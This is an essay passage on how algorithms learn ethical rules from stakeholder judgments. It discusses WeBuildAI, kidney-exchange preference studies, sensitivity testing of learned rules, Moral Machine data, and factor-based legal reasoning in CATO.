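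The 23 participants were donors, volunteers, and staff of the nonprofit and of the recipient organizations. The researchers used the eight features that stakeholders had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed. These included travel time, the poverty rate where an organization's clients live, and the number of weeks since its last donation. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organizations should get a donation, and a program learned a set of weights from the answers. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and compared them with their learned models. Ten of them chose the learned model as the one that better represented their beliefs.

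For each new donation, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients, and a voting rule combines the rankings. *WeBuildAI* reports that participants gave, on average, 46% of the voting power to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipient organizations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. On past donations, the finished algorithm distributed food more equitably than the staff had, without reducing efficiency.

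The process also led people to reconsider features. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organizations and sometimes large ones. When she had to write down a rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter. A principle-induction system could include the same exercise, because an ethicist who has to state a rule may notice that she has been scoring a feature she doesn't think should matter.

But the researchers kept control of the list of features. For example, they left out each organization's type and address because they worried that these would prompt biased answers. They also relied on pantry staff to represent the people who eat the food, partly because the nonprofit had no contact details for them. Leaving these people out affects the scores as well as the votes. A pantry that serves the poorest families in a comfortable neighbourhood will look less needy than it is, and its clients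 would probably be the first to point out the error.

### Who gets the kidney

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues started with a more open question in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). In a kidney exchange, patients who are incompatible with their willing donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and when several sets are equally large, something has to break the tie.

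The researchers asked 100 people online to name four facts about patients that a kidney allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. Age was the most popular, with 80 people in favour and 10 against, but the instructions had mentioned it as an example. Next came health problems caused by behaviour, such as drinking (53 to 5), and other health problems (44 to 9). Only 18 people wanted the policy to consider whether the patient had dependents, so the researchers stopped at three features.

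They then gave each feature two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. A second group of 289 people compared all 28 pairs of the eight possible patients. The young, healthy, light drinker won 94% of her comparisons, and the patient with the opposite values won 6%. In a simulation, an algorithm that used these preferences to break ties matched the first kind of patient nearly twice as often as the second.

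After the public chose the features, the researchers decided what each one meant. Someone who proposes considering age may be thinking of a child and an adult, and may see no important difference between 30 and 45. A survey that offers only the ages 30 and 70 can't reveal this. Freedman and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept and say that a real exchange would need more values for each feature, and advice from experts and patients.

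Three of the same researchers later worked on a study that shows how much the list depends on how people are asked. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney, and asked about features the interviewees hadn't raised. A dozen gave reasons for considering dependents, the feature that hadn't made the list in the earlier survey. People may care about a feature even if they don't think of it within a few minutes.

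### Thresholds and second thoughts

Keswani and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether simple models could represent how people make these decisions. Ten of the 20 interviewees used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. One said the suffering was enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent, so she considered only whether a patient had any dependents. Others thought time on the waiting list mattered only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

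Any system that uses only differences has this problem. The difference between a patient with one dependent and a patient with none is 1, the same as between patients with two and one. The interviewee with the threshold would treat these comparisons differently, but a rule that receives only the difference can't. GenEth can avoid this if the scorer records "has dependents" as a yes or no. The rule then gives the answer she wants, but only because the scorer has already applied her threshold.

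Much of the criticism is aimed at models that add up weighted features, and GenEth's clauses do better than those on at least one point. One interviewee looked first at how many years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependents only if the years were close. If "close" means a difference of less than five years, his policy fits the Andersons' form exactly:

$$(\Delta\text{years} \ge 5) \vee (\Delta\text{years} \ge -4 \wedge \Delta\text{dependents} \ge 1)$$

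Other habits are harder to accommodate. Two people thought a patient's children mattered only if they were young, so the importance of one feature depended on the value of another. Four people changed their minds during the interview. One of them said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, then found himself using them as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty, and some wanted more information about the patients. A training case records one answer and omits these conditions, changes of mind and doubts.

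Twenty interviews can't show how common these habits are, and people don't always know how they reach their decisions. A machine also doesn't have to reason as people do to give good advice. But the changes of mind suggest a hospital that asks its scorers only once, in a hurry, may record opinions they would abandon after ten minutes of discussion.

### Changing one number at a time

Whoever chooses the features and scores, designers can test how much depends on each one. The procedure needs only the training cases and the learning program:

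1. Change one score in one training case by the smallest step the definitions allow, and learn the rule again. Do this for every score.
2. Remove each feature in turn and learn the rule again.
3. Split any feature that covers several things, such as comfort and relief from debilitating symptoms, score the parts separately and learn the rule again.
4. Apply every version of the rule to the same list of cases, including some that nobody used for training, and print each case where the verdict changes.
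5. Keep the original rule, change the scores of each new case by one step and print the verdicts that change.

The fifth step is the one that showed how a single point of autonomy changes MedEthEx's advice in seven of nine situations. The first step gives a different picture. MedEthEx's four training cases allow 15 one-step changes, if a change in harm or benefit moves both actions' scores together as the definitions require. Some of these changes produce two verdicts that no rule of the Andersons' form can fit:

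| Feature | Possible one-step changes | Changes that leave no possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 4 | 3 |
| Harm | 5 | 2 |
| Benefit | 6 | 2 |

During training, the ethicist's verdicts constrain the autonomy scores fairly well, but no verdict checks the doctor's score at the bedside. If the ethicist had given the religious patient's refusal a +1, her verdict on the man who denied his cancer would have contradicted that score.

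Freedman and colleagues ran a related test on their kidney weights. The best-ranked patient had a weight of 1 and the next only 0.24, so they replaced the weights with evenly spaced ones between 0.993 and 1 that kept the same order. The simulated matches hardly changed. This suggests that, at least for breaking ties, critics can focus on the order of the patients rather than the exact numbers. The researchers didn't test the decision to represent age as 30 or 70.

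### What the public's verdicts needed

Data from the Moral Machine website show that removing features can reveal more. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) combined the Moral Machine with the Andersons' learning method. In this framework, experts choose the features, the public supplies the verdicts, and a program learns the rule. The study used 16 dilemmas in which a car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians, with about 15,500 responses from roughly 1,200 visitors. The program scored each action on six duties: to spare as many people, females, adults, law-abiding pedestrians, males and young people as possible. The majority's choice counted as the right answer.

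From these verdicts, the program learned that an action is preferable if it meets either of two clauses:

1. $\Delta\text{female} \ge -3 \,\wedge\, \Delta\text{legal} \ge -2 \,\wedge\, \Delta\text{young} \ge -1$
2. $\Delta\text{legal} \ge -2 \,\wedge\, \Delta\text{male} \ge 2 \,\wedge\, \Delta\text{young} \ge -1$

In all 16 dilemmas the majority spared the people crossing legally, though anyone reading this rule would think the public cared about gender. The right action was always ahead by exactly 3 on the legality duty, so the single condition $\Delta\text{legal} \ge 1$ would still fit every verdict if the designers removed the other five duties. No rule would fit if they removed only legality, because some of the verdicts would then contradict each other.

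The unnecessary conditions can affect new cases. Suppose the car must hit either one person who is crossing legally or five who are crossing illegally, and all six are adults. If they are all men, sparing the law-abiding man meets the first clause and sparing the five meets neither, so the rule spares the one. If they are all women, sparing the law-abiding woman is behind by 4 on sparing females and level on sparing males. Neither option then meets either clause, so the rule ranks neither above the other. Nobody voted for this difference, which comes from the order in which the program happened to raise the bounds.

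Awad and colleagues recognise that the data point to a policy of sparing the law-abiding. To state it more plainly, they try a second method, which makes the rule as narrow as the cases allow. But the rule they print allows an action to be behind by 3 on legality, which hardly expresses that policy. This seems to be because their worked table uses an invented set of verdicts from earlier in the paper. With the public's verdicts, the same method would express the policy by requiring an action to be ahead by 3 on legality.

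A designer can also add a feature the experts left out. The dilemmas specify whether the car stays on course or swerves, but no duty represents this. Each pair of groups appears twice with the positions reversed, and the majority spared the same group both times, so the omission did no harm for these verdicts, at least.

None of these methods can reveal a consideration that the dilemmas left out. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no mechanism for choosing features, and suggest that citizens might propose them and experts screen them. The experts would then need to publish the features they rejected so that the public could object.

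### Arguing over a factor

Lawyers routinely argue about how to describe a case as well as how to decide it, and AI researchers have tried to model both. HYPO, which Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed in the 1980s, constructs arguments about trade secrets by comparing a dispute with earlier ones. Its successor CATO, which Vincent Aleven built with Ashley to teach law students, describes each case with a list of *factors*. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side, and in CATO it is either present or absent.

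One of the cases that researchers in this field often use is *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, which an Alabama court decided in 1987. Tony Mason, who owned a bar, had invented a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. He gave the recipe only to his bartenders and told them to keep it to themselves. Then he described it to a sales representative from the distillery, which later used the drink in its advertising. CATO's description of the case has five factors:

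| Factor | Side it favours |
|---|---|
| Mason took security measures | Mason |
| The product was unique | Mason |
| The distillery knew the information was confidential | Mason |
| Mason disclosed the recipe in negotiations | Distillery |
| Others could work out the recipe from the product | Distillery |

The distillery's lawyer could accept this list and cite precedents in which factors like the last two were decisive. She could also question whether telling bartenders to keep quiet counts as a security measure if they sign nothing. Mason's lawyer could reply that a small bar needs less protection than a factory, and look for an earlier case where a court accepted something similar. On the last factor, they could argue about whether an experienced bartender could identify the ingredients by taste. The lawyers may agree about everything Mason did and still disagree about which factors are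 present.

John Horty and Trevor Bench-Capon have made precise what happens once the factors are settled. On their account, a court that decides for one side gives a reason made up of some of the factors on that side, and thereby ranks the reason above all the factors on the other. If a court decided for Mason because of his security measures and what the distillery knew, its decision would establish that

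$$\{\text{security, knew}\} > \{\text{disclosed, copyable}\}$$

Later courts must not reverse this ranking. They can still decide for a distillery if the new case has another factor in the distillery's favor, for instance if the bar owner had printed the recipe on his menu.

Like GenEth, this part starts from an agreed description and learns from decided cases which considerations outweigh which. The argument about whether Mason's instructions were a security measure comes earlier, and GenEth has no equivalent. Bench-Capon and others have also modelled that earlier stage, treating the steps from evidence to facts and from facts to factors as arguments open to attack.

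An ethics system could keep a similar record of how the facts lead to the score. For the patient who refuses an antibiotic, the doctor would enter an argument along with the +1: "His congregation is pressuring him, because two of its members answered my questions for him." The patient could reply that he had asked them to come because he was tired, and offer to repeat his refusal in private. If he repeated it, the argument for the +1 would fail, and the score would return to +2 unless the doctor had another reason. Liao and colleagues' system already allows one sensor reading to defeat another, so in principle it could handle such exchanges if someone wrote the rules that lead from facts to scores.

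It would also help if an ethics committee published its decisions on what counted as pressure. A doctor who wanted to depart from a precedent would then have to point to a difference between the patients. The scores would still depend on someone's judgement of whether two patients are relevantly alike, and the committee could repeat its mistakes. But a precedent can replace a vague question, such as whether the patient was "sufficiently free of external constraints", with one that is easier to check, such as whether he said the same thing in private.

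In court, each side usually has a lawyer, a judge hears both, and the loser may be able to appeal. A patient alone with a robot at night has none of these, and if he may have collapsed, the robot shouldn't wait for an argument before it calls for help. He would need someone to hear his objection the next morning who has the authority to change how the robot scores his next refusal.
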